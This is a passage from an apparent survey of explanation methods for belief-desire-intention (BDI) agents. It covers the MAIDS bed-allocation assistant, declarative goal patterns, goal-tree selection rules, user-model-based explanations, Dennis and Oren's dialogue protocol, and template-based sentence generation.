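According to Wong and colleagues, most earlier BDI dialogue systems helped users with tasks such as accessing email. *Modeling a Conversational Agent using BDI Framework* (Ichida and Meneguzzi, 2023) also addresses task-oriented dialogue, and combines BDI with machine learning. *MAIDS* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2023) presents a more elaborate framework, built on Jason, for conversations in which people and several software agents argue about a decision. Its example is the allocation of hospital beds.

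Like any Jason agent, an agent in MAIDS has a plan library and a set of intentions, but its beliefs come in three parts. The first contains facts and rules about the subject, including defeasible rules, which hold unless there is a good enough argument against them. The second is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines classes and relations, such as which kind of care a bed provides. The third is a theory of mind, which records what the other participants believe, want and intend.

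A platform such as Google's Dialogflow first classifies the user's message under an "intent", which is Dialogflow's label for a type of message, not an intention. An interface called Dial4JaCa then passes the result to an agent that represents the user. This agent also uses templates to turn the assistant's formal replies into sentences. It has a profile of the user, so it can give an expert fewer explanatory details than a beginner.

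The agents in MAIDS converse through a small set of speech acts. An agent that asserts a claim commits itself to defending it, and the claim goes into a store of commitments that all the participants can see. Another agent may accept, question or challenge the claim. After a challenge, the first agent has to justify the claim with the facts and rules that support it. It can do this because agents assert only what they have an acceptable argument for, and the software records the sequence of rules that led to each conclusion. The justification therefore changes when the rules change, unlike the domestic robot's apology, which would be the same whatever rule lay behind it.

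A challenge can also open a subdialogue, which suspends the main argument. If the disputed claim depends on the ontology, the agents can discuss whether a bed belongs to a certain class. The main argument then resumes, with the result added to their commitments if they agreed. A subdialogue can also address whether a participant has a certain belief, desire or intention. Engelmann and colleagues assume that agents have perfect introspection, so a participant can correct a mistaken record of its desires by stating the right ones. This is reasonable for a program looking up its own goals, but it covers only what the program has stored, so the domestic robot could satisfy the assumption and still never mention health. The bed-allocation system does not yet use subdialogues about mental attitudes, which its designers list as future work.

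In the hospital example, when an operator asks whether any female surgical bed is free, the assistant records that the operator wants to allocate one to a patient. The operator proposes bed 203b, but a nurse objects that the patient needs the smallest room with the fewest occupied beds, and the assistant records this as the nurse's desire. The operator then suggests bed 202b. In an ontological subdialogue, the nurse allows an exception to the usual rules if the patients sharing the room are of the same gender and need the same type of care. The assistant points out that 202b is still unsuitable because it is for minimal care and the patient needs intensive care. The operator's desire for a bed is still on record, so the assistant offers to suggest another. The program that searches for good allocations finds nothing that satisfies the nurse's restriction, so the assistant asks to use her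 exception. With her permission, it finds bed 201a, which the operator books.

The assistant thus keeps an explicit and useful record of what other participants want. The published excerpts show it storing desires of the operator and the nurse but none of its own, and its offer to find another bed comes from a plan that responds to the operator's desire. Engelmann and colleagues' claim that a system of this kind is fully explainable, because an explicit plan produces everything it says, seems too strong. An explicit plan also produces the domestic robot's apology, but that plan contains the reason for the limit only as a piece of text.

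Two staff members at a university hospital in Brazil tried the bed-allocation system with invented data and filled in a questionnaire. One had managed beds for nine years, and the other was the hospital's medical coordinator. Both found the chatbot's answers and explanations easy to understand. They also found that its rules omitted some of the hospital's, such as those for patients with infections, and that its explanations sometimes did not match the reasons the hospital would use. Two people are too few to show how staff in general would respond, but their criticism shows that a clear explanation can report the program's rules correctly and still give a bad reason for putting a patient in a bed. The hospital's managers asked for help deploying the system, and in 2023 its designers planned to correct the rules and test it on real historical data before deployment.

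### Goals as states and goals as triggers

The domestic robot's refuse plan has only one step, which is to apologize. Once the robot has apologized, the plan is complete, and AgentSpeak treats the goal `has(owner,beer)` as achieved even though the owner has no beer.

A system that describes the robot from its records would repeat the mistake. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) turns the logs of Jason agents into first-person statements by filling in templates. When an intention finishes, the template makes the agent say that it has satisfied the corresponding desire. In the sketch above, the robot would say, in exact agreement with its log, that it has satisfied its desire that the owner has a beer, immediately after refusing to bring one.

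The trouble is that `has(owner,beer)` is only the name of an event that triggers plans. In Sardina and Padgham's terms, it gives the robot a task to carry out and not a state to reach. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, show how programmers can turn such a task into a state to reach without changing AgentSpeak. They begin with a robot that has to reach a location:

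    +!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(X,Y).

If the battery charge is above 0.2, the robot carries out the action `go`. The plan succeeds if the action does, whether or not the robot arrives. Their remedy is to add a test at the end:

    +!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(X,Y); ?l(X,Y).

The question mark makes the robot check whether it believes it is at the location. If it does not, the plan fails, and the programmer can supply another plan that tries again. In the full pattern, every plan for the goal ends with this test. One more plan does nothing if the robot is already there, and another drops the goal as soon as the robot believes it has arrived, even if someone carried it. Hübner and colleagues call a goal treated this way declarative, because it represents a state of affairs, and they call the untested kind procedural.

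An agent with a procedural goal can truthfully say which routine it is running and whether the routine has finished, but its only information about the routine's purpose is the goal's name. An agent with a declarative goal can say what state it is trying to reach, whether it believes it has reached that state, and that it is trying again because its last attempt did not work.

It is hard to tell from the agent's records which kind of goal it has. The robot's current goal appears in the same form, such as `l(3,4)`, in both versions of the program, which differ in the code of their plans. A system that composes statements from goal names would therefore produce the same sentence for both, though only the declarative goal would justify it.

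Applying the pattern to the domestic robot reveals the original program's mistake, because the test `?has(owner,beer)` would fail after the apology. The robot would then record a failure and could report it. If the programmer had also told it to retry after every failure, the refuse plan would apply again, and the robot would keep apologizing until the limit no longer applied. A programmer might do better to name the goal something like `answer_request(beer)`, which the robot does achieve by refusing politely.

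The daily limit needs a different sort of goal, called a maintenance goal, because the robot has to keep a condition true. Hübner and colleagues observe that AgentSpeak has no explicit construct for maintenance goals, which programmers have to build into their plans by hand, and they also offer patterns for doing this. If the programmer gave the limit its own goal, the robot could list among its goals that the owner should have no more than a certain number of beers a day. To say that this was for the sake of the owner's health, the robot would also need a health goal above the limit in the goal tree.

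## Answering "why did you do that?"

Suppose the domestic robot's programmer has turned the daily limit into a goal and put the owner's health above it in the goal tree. When the owner asks why he can't have a beer, the robot can truthfully cite its belief that he has reached the limit, its goal of keeping him within the limit, or its goal of keeping him healthy. Reciting all of these would be tedious, and a larger tree could offer dozens of goals and beliefs for a single action, so the robot needs a rule for choosing among them.

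The question is also ambiguous. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, divide it into five questions, which they illustrate with a person who has phoned a friend:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What was the goal? | To wish him a happy birthday |
| Why have that goal? | He appreciates birthday calls |
| Why does the action achieve it? | Phoning people lets you talk to them |
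| Why at that moment? | Today is his birthday |
| Why not do something else? | A call is more personal than an email |

A goal tree shows which goal an action served, and often why the agent had that goal. The belief that made a plan usable may explain why the agent acted when it did. But a programmer can write a plan for phoning friends without storing the fact that phones let people talk. The tree alone also does not show why the agent phoned instead of sending an email.

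### Choosing by position in the tree

The simplest rules take no account of the listener and choose a reason by its position relative to the action. The same three researchers compared four such rules in 2010, in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, using a virtual firefighter from a training exercise. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, discuss the rules with the example of someone who cycles to the shop to buy ingredients. With a few details added, the tree might be:

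    make pancakes
      buy ingredients
        take money
        go to the shop
          cycle to the shop  (or drive)
        pay for the flour

If someone asks the agent why it cycled to the shop, the four rules give different answers:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| The goal directly above the action | "I wanted to go to the shop." |
| The goal two levels above | "I wanted to buy ingredients." |
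| The belief that made the action usable | "The car had a flat tyre." |
| The goal or action that comes next | "I was going to pay for the flour." |

The rules need the goal tree, and they also need a log because the agent's beliefs may have changed by the time anyone asks. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent logs its mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log on request.

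The goal directly above is a poor answer here because cycling and driving are alternative ways of going to the shop, and that goal only describes what they have in common. For alternatives like these, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues recommend giving the goal two levels up. For other actions, they recommend giving the goal directly above together with the belief, a combination that was favoured in three small user studies. They add the next goal only when the action is one of several that a goal requires and that goal is itself a step in a sequence.

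A rule could also select the goal at the top of the tree. "I wanted to make pancakes" is true, but it would explain taking money and paying for the flour equally well, so the listener learns little from it about the bicycle.

Any rule based on position in the tree depends on how the designer arranged it. Harbers and colleagues found this when they built a negotiation-training agent that plays a job applicant while the trainee plays the employer. The goals in their first tree were the stages of a negotiation, so the agent's explanations were that it proposed a 40-hour week because it wanted to explore both sides' wishes about working hours, and accepted a good bid because it wanted to go through the bidding phase. They then rebuilt the tree around the applicant's life, and the agent now proposed 40 hours because it wanted time to prepare for a trip, and accepted a good bid because it wanted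 to travel round the world in a year.

The new reasons are much more useful to a trainee who is learning to ask about the other side's interests. However, the two agents behave identically, so nobody could tell from their behavior which reasons were right. This does little harm when the agent is playing a character, but in a system that gives people advice, a designer could make the stated reasons more appealing without changing what the system does.

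One suggestion in *Guidelines* has a stronger form of this problem. To make an agent's explanations more informative, a designer may make an action also conditional on background beliefs that the agent always holds. Since these conditions never fail, they never affect what the agent does. An explanation that cites such a belief would match the agent's records, but it would not be faithful because the belief made no difference to the action.

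### The lowest goal the user does not know about

When Eva asks a question, the goal directly above it is usually to know the answer. Cohen and Galescu point out that Eva would therefore give obvious explanations if it used an earlier algorithm, which always took the goal immediately above an action. Eva consults its user model instead.

When Eva asks "How old are you?" and the user replies "Why do you ask?", Eva finds the act the user is asking about and follows the links upwards from it. These links show what the act was meant to achieve, what that would make possible, and which further goal each goal depends on. Eva stops at the lowest goal that the user does not already believe Eva has.

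Cohen and Galescu word this test slightly differently, as whether the user already believes the content of the goal. Taken literally, that wording would select the wrong goal. The content of the lowest goal is that Eva knows the user's age, and the user has no reason to believe this, since Eva has just asked. Their discussion of the example makes clear that they mean whether the user knows about the goal.

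There are three main candidates for the answer:

| Eva's goal | Does the user know of it? | As an answer |
|---|---|---|
| To know her age | Yes, from the question | Too obvious |
| To know whether she is eligible | No | Chosen |
| To get her vaccinated | Yes, she has confirmed that she wants this | Too remote |

Eva assumes that both parties understand what a question is meant to achieve, so it treats its goal of knowing her age as something she already knows. It replies that it needs to determine whether she is eligible for the vaccine, without considering the goal of vaccinating her. Eva still does not know her age, so it keeps the goal that led to the question, apologizes, and asks again.

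She is 45, and under the eligibility rules a person of that age must be an essential worker to qualify. Eva asks for her occupation, she asks why, and Eva answers that it needs to determine whether she is an essential worker. It does not mention eligibility this time because it now has a lower-level goal that she has not heard about.

A fixed rule of naming the goal two levels up would have given much the same answers in both cases. The user model would matter more if she asked "why?" again. By then Eva would have told her about both checks, and she had already confirmed that she wanted the vaccination, so an up-to-date user model would show that she knew about every goal in this part of the tree, leaving no new goal to name. She would probably want to hear the eligibility rule itself, which Eva stores and has just used to decide what to ask. That rule is a belief rather than a goal, so adding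 a belief to the answer, as Harbers, Broekens and colleagues recommend, would help here.

Eva also explains some of its actions before anyone asks. For example, it can tell a customer that it needs to identify their phone to help file a claim. Identifying the phone is a precondition of filing the claim, and Eva presents it as its own goal. Before giving the explanation, Eva checks whether the customer already believes it, as it does before informing anyone of anything. Its designers have also marked some preconditions as common knowledge. Eva assumes everyone knows that people have to be at a vaccination centre to get vaccinated there, so it gives the user directions without explaining why she needs them.

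Eva's rule takes a plan and a user model and returns a single goal. Cohen and Galescu acknowledge that choosing well would require a theory of what is obvious to a listener, which they leave to future research. A goal can be obvious even if the user model does not record that the user knows of it. For example, many people would guess why a vaccination service asks for their age.

An action may also have more than one reason, which makes it harder to explain. Eva can have two intentions to perform the same act, each depending on a different goal, and if it drops one intention, the other remains. Suppose a clinic's system asks for a patient's age both to check her eligibility and to choose the dose. If it follows only one chain of goals to explain the question, it gives one true reason and omits the other. Montese, in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, criticizes existing methods for often assuming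 that an agent has a single goal or a set of independent goals.

### When the user model is wrong

A rule that consults a user model can go wrong even if the agent's record of its own goals is perfect. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, work out how. They define an explanation by its effect on a particular listener. A statement α explains a fact β to a listener i when

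Expl(i, α, β) = [α]ᵢ (Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

[α]ᵢ means "after i revises their beliefs to include α", Bᵢ means "i believes", and ⊥ is a contradiction. So α explains β if accepting α leads the listener to believe β without making their beliefs inconsistent. An explanation can contradict something the listener believed before, because listeners can revise their beliefs as well as add to them.

In Shvo and colleagues' example, Mary shares a house with Bob and Tom. Overnight, rain came through a hole in the roof and wet the floor. Bob knows about the hole but slept in a windowless room and missed the rain. Tom noticed the rain but has been away and hasn't heard about the hole. To explain the wet floor, Mary only needs to tell Bob that it rained and Tom that the roof has a hole.

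She can go wrong by misjudging what Bob believes. If she forgets that he knows about the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which is more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him only about the hole, and he still cannot understand why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she tells him nothing.

Eva can make similar errors. If its user model doesn't record that the user knows about the eligibility check, Eva may explain the check to her again. If the model wrongly records that she knows about it, perhaps because a relative heard the explanation on the same phone, Eva skips the most useful answer. It moves on to the vaccination, which she has already confirmed she wants, and may find nothing to tell her. Eva's unprompted explanations are more likely to fail by leaving something out. For example, Eva assumes everyone knows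 that the user must go to the centre, so a user who expects a nurse to visit her at home may be puzzled by Eva's directions.

The reasons in these cases can be faithful, since they match the goals that led Eva to act. They fail because they do not explain what the user doesn't understand. Checking Eva's statements against its goal tree would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in Eva's record of the user.

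Shvo and colleagues describe several remedies. The explainer can ask the listener what they know, or use a learning method to build a simple model of them. It can also look for an explanation that would work for every listener it considers possible. If Mary cannot remember which housemate knew what, she can mention both the rain and the hole. Either housemate will then understand, though each will also hear something they already know.

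### Deciding when to explain

Eva mostly waits for a question, but people watching a robot may be confused and not ask one. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) propose one algorithm that decides when the robot should explain itself and another that decides what it should say, and they implement both in Jason. They designed the algorithms after a survey in which people wanted explanations mainly for surprising actions.

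In their example, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the dirty cups on the table into the dishwasher. Although the table is nearer, the robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. The following sketch uses their names for the two plans and for the actions in the second, and fills in the rest:

    +!storeUsedCup : on(cup,table)
      <- !openDishwasherIfNeeded;
         navigateTo(table); take(cup);
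         navigateTo(dishwasher); load(cup).

    +!openDishwasherIfNeeded : dishwasherDoor(closed)
      <- navigateTo(dishwasher); openDoor(dishwasher).

The robot decides when to explain by keeping a set N(a) for each action a, which contains the actions the user expects to follow a. A designer can fill these sets in advance for actions that belong together, such as opening a door and going through it. If the next action is not in the set, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the set, so that it does not have to explain the same pair again. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every action the first time it follows a given action.

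Suppose the robot has just entered the kitchen, and the set for entering the kitchen contains only going to the table. Going to the dishwasher is missing, so the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the set. Next it compares going to the dishwasher with opening the door. If the designer has listed these as a natural pair, opening the door needs no explanation.

This works only if the robot compares each action with the one it performed before, even when the two belong to different plans. Wang and colleagues describe the check this way in general terms, but their printed algorithm compares only consecutive steps within a single plan, so it never tests a plan's first step. In the sketch, going to the dishwasher is the first step of its plan, so the printed algorithm would miss the action that surprised the user.

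To decide what to say, the robot collects the context conditions of the current intention and of all the intentions above it, a set that Wang and colleagues call Γ. It then goes through the remaining steps of the current plan, starting with the surprising action, until it finds one that changes something in Γ. It returns Γ along with the steps up to and including that one. If no step changes anything in Γ, it returns all the remaining steps of the plan.

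In the kitchen, Γ contains two conditions, that the dishwasher door is closed and that there is a cup on the table. Going to the dishwasher changes neither, but opening the door changes the first. The result is therefore

    Γ      = { dishwasherDoor(closed), on(cup,table) }
    steps  = ( navigateTo(dishwasher), openDoor(dishwasher) )

A short sentence based on this might be "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." It combines a belief with an aim, as Harbers, Broekens and colleagues recommend, but the aim is the next step that will change one of the conditions, not a goal from higher in the tree.

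The printed formula for Γ also has a slip. It includes the conditions of the intentions above the current one but omits the current intention's own condition, which the accompanying text includes. In the sketch, the explanation would then leave out the closed door, and the robot would say it was going to the dishwasher because there was a cup on the table, which is exactly what puzzled the user. Both slips are easy to correct, but they show how a small error in an explanation algorithm can produce a fluent answer that doesn't address the user's question, even when the robot itself works correctly.

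Even the corrected version explains only that the robot has to open the dishwasher because the door is closed, not why it does so before fetching the cups. One of the explanations that Wang and colleagues wrote for their survey includes the missing fact that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding items. The algorithm would include this fact only if the programmer had made it a context condition. If the programmer just put the steps in a workable order, none of the conditions that the algorithm collects would contain the reason for that order.

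The sets of expected actions are a very simple user model, which records pairs of actions but not the user's beliefs about the reasons for them. Once the robot has explained why it went to the dishwasher after entering the kitchen, it will treat that pair as expected, even if next time it goes there because of a leak. The sets may also include pairs the user has never seen. The robot marks actions and updates the sets when it adopts a plan, but gives each explanation just before the action. If it abandons the plan before then, the user neither sees the action nor hears the explanation, and the robot will not explain that pair next time either. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping separate sets for each user, since someone who did not hear the order to clean the kitchen may not know why the robot is going there. The robot would then have to track who saw and heard what.

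### Explaining a preference

When the domestic robot could either order beer or apologize, its goal tree contains no reason for choosing one over the other. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues supply such reasons by adding what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls valuings, which are positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. Malle counts valuings, along with beliefs and desires, among the reasons people give for what they do.

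Their example is Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and wants coffee. He has three options, each with a condition and a description of what it offers:

| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in the kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | None |
| Machine in Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | None |
| Coffee shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

The descriptions also include the distance to each place. Jo cares most about real coffee, and less about saving money and staying close by. The software takes the goal tree with these descriptions and preferences, a trace of what Jo did, and a question about one of his actions. If that action is not in the trace, the question makes no sense, so the software does not try to answer it.

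Suppose Jo has money and could borrow a staff card, but Ann is out, and he goes to the shop for coffee. The software builds the explanation he gives from three facts: he had money, which made the shop possible; Ann was out, which ruled out her office; and he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's, his other available option. If Ann had been in and he had still gone to the shop, his explanation would have been that he had money and preferred the shop's coffee to both alternatives.

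The method also covers recovery from failure. If Jo sets out for Ann's office but she leaves before he arrives, he goes to the shop instead. His explanation then includes his failed attempt to get coffee from her office. An explanation based only on the successful plan would leave out this attempt, even though its failure is the reason he went to the shop.

Winikoff and colleagues also tighten some of the simpler rules. They count a later action as a reason for an earlier one only if the earlier action brings about something the later one requires and the later one cannot happen without it. Jo can say he went to the kitchen because he had to be there to get coffee, but not merely because getting coffee came next. They leave out any goal whose children are alternatives, which removes "because I wanted to go to the shop" from the cyclist's answer but keeps the goal of buying ingredients.

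The output is a set of reasons, which may be long. If someone asks Jo why he paid at the shop, he can answer that he had money, that the shop has the best coffee, that he had to pay to get it, and that he wanted its coffee. Some length may be worthwhile, since Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report survey evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. But the inputs contain no user model, so if Ann asked, Jo might tell her that she had not been in her office, which she already knows. The full method includes a step for filtering the reasons, but that step cannot remove what Ann already knows without a record of it.

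Explanations based on valuings can also be unfaithful, because the descriptions and preferences explain Jo's choice only if the program used them to choose. An AgentSpeak designer could attach them to existing plans and leave the selection function unchanged. If that function took the first usable plan in the file, and the shop came first, Jo would still explain that he preferred the shop's coffee. But he would have gone to the shop even if his recorded preferences had been reversed.

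## Finding where user and agent disagree

Eva and the kitchen robot decide what to explain by consulting a record of what the user knows or expects, and that record may be wrong. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, start without such a record. They assume an action puzzles the user because the user's picture of the agent differs somewhere from what happened inside it. The user and the agent then question each other until one of them finds a difference. The difference might be a plan that only one of them knows about, a different ranking of two plans, or something the agent perceived and the user didn't.

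### SimpleBDI

Dennis and Oren define the method for a small language of their own, SimpleBDI. A program is an ordered list of plans. Each plan has a context condition, here called its guard, followed by changes to the agent's beliefs and at most one action. Their example is a rover that has to drive to a waypoint, drive on to a sampling site, and drill:

    take_sample_message
      -> -take_sample_message, +goal_at_location

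    safe_terrain, at_start, goal_at_location
      -> +at_waypoint, -at_start, do(move1)

    safe_terrain, at_waypoint, goal_at_location
      -> +at_location, -at_waypoint,
         -goal_at_location, +goal_take_sample, do(move2)

    at_location, goal_take_sample
      -> -goal_take_sample, do(drill)

A plus sign to the right of an arrow adds a belief, and a minus sign there removes one. The program repeats three stages, a simplified version of the usual reasoning cycle. In the perception stage, it updates its beliefs from outside events, called percepts. In the selection stage, it takes the first plan in the list whose guard matches its beliefs. In the execution stage, it changes its beliefs as the plan specifies and performs the plan's action. Each stage takes one unit of time, and the sequence of beliefs, selected plans and actions forms a trace.

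The method assumes that the user also has a trace, their own account of what the agent believed, selected and did at each moment. Neither side can see the other's trace, so they have to find the difference by talking.

### The moves

An outsider can see only the agent's actions, so every dialogue begins with a question about why the agent did or did not do something at a particular time. The rules then limit what each side may reply:

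| Move | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Why didn't you do A? | I did. / Why did you expect A? |
| Why did you do A? | I didn't. / I selected plan P. |
| I selected plan P. | I agree. / Why P? / I don't have P. / I selected another plan. / My other plan takes precedence. |
| Why P? | Belief B held from one time to another (for each belief in P's guard). |
| B held. | I agree. / Why did B hold? / B did not hold. |
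| B did not hold. | I agree. / Why not? |
| Why did B hold, or not hold? | I perceived it. / A plan changed it. |

A participant can claim precedence only after both sides have named a plan. A question or assertion stays open until it gets a suitable reply, and the dialogue ends when nothing is open. Agreeing, citing a percept, claiming precedence, saying that one has no plan, and saying that an action did or did not happen need no reply. A percept comes from outside the program, so the program cannot explain it further.

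Participants may assert only what their own traces contain. Each also keeps track of what the other has asserted and denied. In a shortened notation, let M[T] be the beliefs in a participant's own trace at time T, O[T] those that the other side has asserted, and N[T] those that it has denied. The participant has found a disagreement about beliefs when

O[T] ⊈ M[T]  or  N[T] ∩ M[T] ≠ ∅

This means the other side has asserted something missing from the participant's own trace, or denied something in it. Similar tests detect disagreements about plans, percepts and actions. O and N amount to a user model that the agent builds during the conversation from what the user says.

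### Why the rover stopped

In Dennis and Oren's own example, the rover has reached the waypoint and stopped. The user expected it to drive on to the sampling site, and asks why it did not perform `move2` at time 17. The rover asks why the user expected that. The user replies that the rover should have selected the third plan at time 16, and the rover asks why. The user then gives the conditions in the plan's guard one at a time, and the rover checks each against its trace:

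| Condition at time 16 | User's trace | Rover's trace |
|---|---|---|
| The rover is at the waypoint | True since 14 | True since 14 |
| It has the goal of reaching the site | True since 11 | True since 11 |
| The terrain is safe | True since 6 | False since 15 |

The rover agrees with the first two conditions and denies the third. The user asks why, and the rover answers that at time 15 it perceived that the terrain was no longer safe. Nothing is left to resolve, so the dialogue ends.

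The dialogue takes twelve moves to give the user one fact, and the user does much of the explaining. Only one plan contains `move2`, so the rover could have checked that plan's guard and given the reason immediately. In a larger program, several plans might have produced the missing action, and each might have failed for a different reason. By asking what the user expected, the agent learns which plan the user had in mind.

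### What the proofs guarantee

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, since answers to questions about plans and beliefs lead back to earlier times and nothing comes before time 0. They also prove that neither side forms a false picture of the other's trace unless it started with one. Their main result is that if the two participants' traces contain different actions at the same time, some dialogue reaches the root of the disagreement. That dialogue ends with a percept, a claim of precedence, or a plan that one side lacks.

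The result shows that such a dialogue exists, but a user who opens with the wrong question may not find it. If the user had asked the rover why it performed `move2`, the rover could only have replied that it hadn't, and the dialogue would have ended without mentioning the terrain. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022), a longer journal version, adds a strategy that prevents this. Participants may ask "why" only about something that conflicts with their own trace, and they must ask such a question whenever they can. The strategy also reduces digressions, which were so common that Dennis and Oren selected the dialogues they printed from a large number, choosing ones that made sense.

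The proofs also guarantee only that at least one participant can identify the disagreement, and that participant may not be the user. In another of Dennis and Oren's examples, a robot inspects a nuclear waste store. The user asks why it inspected the barrels and not the wall, and each side names the plan it thought applied. The user then claims that the wall plan takes precedence, which ends the dialogue. The robot now knows that they rank the plans differently, but the user has not heard the robot's ranking. Dennis and Oren remark that telling the user would be easy, but they leave it outside the dialogue.

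In the journal version, the robot's two plans have equal priority, and it chooses between them at random. That version's rules let a participant claim precedence for a plan of equal priority, but the listener records that plan as having higher priority. If the robot had made the claim first, the user would have concluded that it ranked barrels above walls, even though it had no preference.

All the proofs assume that both sides apply the rules of SimpleBDI correctly. A person might forget a belief or overlook a plan that applied, and Dennis and Oren leave such mistakes to future work. A second program could meet the assumption more easily than a person. *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents* (Yan, 2025) lists the method among the ways one BDI agent can request an explanation from another.

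### Causes and purposes

The rover correctly tells the user why it stopped, but the method is weaker for stating objectives. SimpleBDI has no separate goals, so programmers represent them as beliefs with names such as `goal_at_location`. In the rover dialogue, the goal of reaching the site appears only as one condition in a guard, but this still usefully confirms that the rover has not given up on the site.

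If the user asked why the rover had that goal, the rover would answer that its first plan had added the goal, that the plan applied because it had a `take_sample_message`, and that it had perceived the message. The user might guess from the message's name that the rover was going to collect a sample. But while the rover waits at the waypoint, it has no beliefs about a sample, because the third plan adds `goal_take_sample` only when the rover drives to the site. A goal tree would place reaching the site below taking the sample, so an explanation could move from one to the other. This dialogue instead traces earlier events back to a percept, a missing plan or a ranking. It doesn't give the reason for a ranking, which only the programmer may know.

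Tracing causes can still reveal a mistake that a stated goal would hide. The journal version gives the rover's third plan as an example of an achievement goal, which is declarative in Hübner and colleagues' sense. But the plan lacks the final test they recommend, and it removes the goal and adds the belief `at_location` in the same step as the driving. If the wheels slipped, the rover would believe it had arrived and start drilling in the wrong place. Its stated goal, to take a sample, would not reveal the mistake. A user who asked why it believed it was at the site would learn that the belief came from the driving plan, not from a sensor.

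A user may also want to know what an agent is trying to achieve without disagreeing with anything it has done. Dennis and Oren allow for confirmatory dialogues, in which the two sides check that their traces match, but have not worked out an efficient strategy for these. Even with such a strategy, the user would have to begin with an action, because no move lets the user ask the agent about its goal.

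Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, object that the dialogue method depends on machinery running alongside the agent's own execution. The objection applies mainly to agents written in richer languages such as Jason. Someone would have to translate their programs and traces into SimpleBDI, and Dennis and Oren acknowledge that producing meaningful dialogues this way would be difficult. AgentSpeaX draws explanations directly from time-stamped traces of AgentSpeak agents and labels desires, beliefs and preferences separately. A cleaning robot that has picked up garbage can report that it believed garbage was there, wanted to take it to the bin, and preferred this to exploring further. This states an objective much more directly than the dialogue method does. However, the rules explain what the agent did, so they would not apply directly to a rover that simply stopped.

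### Trials with people

Dennis and Oren did not test their method on people. The participant labelled "human" in their printed dialogues is a second program that received different percepts. They expected the method to help users understand an agent's behaviour, but left testing this to future work.

*Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems*, a later paper by Dennis with Xu, Collenette and colleagues, adapts the method to programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules. These programs have no actions or goals, so the paper's trial tests the idea of searching for a disagreement, not the explanation of BDI agents. The test system gave advice on Covid-19 restrictions. In one example, it concludes that Harry and Sara are not allowed to meet because it has no record of Harry's vaccination. The user asks why not, the system asks why the user thinks they are allowed to, and the questions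 lead to the missing fact.

The 24 volunteers each received facts and rules that differed slightly from the system's, and tried to find the difference. Each of them used a dialogue in one scenario and a proof tree, a diagram of the system's reasoning, in another. Twenty preferred the dialogue, and 18 found it easy. Converting the published percentages into numbers of people gives these results:

| Scenarios | Found the difference with a tree | Found it with a dialogue |
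|---|---|---|
| Two in which the tree only marked the conclusion unprovable | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Four with a fuller tree | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The dialogue's whole advantage therefore came from cases in which the tree gave no reasons. In those cases, as in the rover's, the user wants to know why something did not follow. A written list of the failed rules and their unmet conditions might have worked as well, but the trial did not include one. Xu and colleagues concede that the rules placed a high cognitive load on the volunteers, even though the volunteers came from a computer science department and had help from a program that offered them only legal replies. A SimpleBDI user would also have to keep track of times and the order of plans.

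Xu (2023), in *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems*, plans a second stage in which the system would also explain conclusions that the user accepts. A trial with a BDI agent would need to test whether users understood the agent's goals as well as whether they found the disagreement. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) uses a suitable test, asking participants to predict what a system will do in cases they have not seen. Users of the rover could be asked to predict what it would do if the terrain became safe again. It would drive on, because it is still at the waypoint and has the goal of reaching the site. A user who remembered only that the terrain was unsafe might think the rover had abandoned its mission.

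## Putting an agent's goals into everyday language

The rover and its user settle their disagreement by exchanging expressions such as `goal_at_location`. Few users could follow or take part in such a conversation, so most need a program that turns the agent's records into sentences, and the user's sentences into beliefs, goals or questions that the agent can process. Mistranslating the agent's records misinforms the user about the agent's goals, and mistranslating the user's sentences can give the agent a false belief or an unwanted goal.

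### From a formula to a sentence

The simplest translator uses templates, which are phrases with gaps to fill. When Eva asks for the user's age, the goal it gives as its reason is, in slightly shortened form,

    pgoal(sys, knowif(sys, eligible(user, covid_vaccine)), Q)

where `knowif` stands for knowing whether something is true. A program could translate this from the outside inwards, using one phrase for each symbol:

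| Symbol | Phrase |
|---|---|
| `pgoal(sys, ...)` | I need to ... |
| `knowif(sys, ...)` | determine whether ... |
| `eligible(X, Y)` | X is eligible for Y |
| `user` | you |
| `covid_vaccine` | the Covid vaccine |

After the program corrects the verb, the sentence is "I need to determine whether you are eligible for the Covid vaccine." Eva's published answer is the same sentence with "The reason is that" in front. Cohen and Galescu leave out the details of their generator, so the table is only a plausible reconstruction, but they do equate "want" and "need" with persistent goals.

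A template always turns the same formula into the same words, so a developer can check each phrase once. The hospital-bed assistant's replies come from templates, as do the first-person statements that Yan, Burattini and colleagues derive from agents' logs. But complicated formulas produce awkward sentences. Eva's goal in asking for an appointment date would become something like "I need to know the date such that you want me to make you an appointment on that date."

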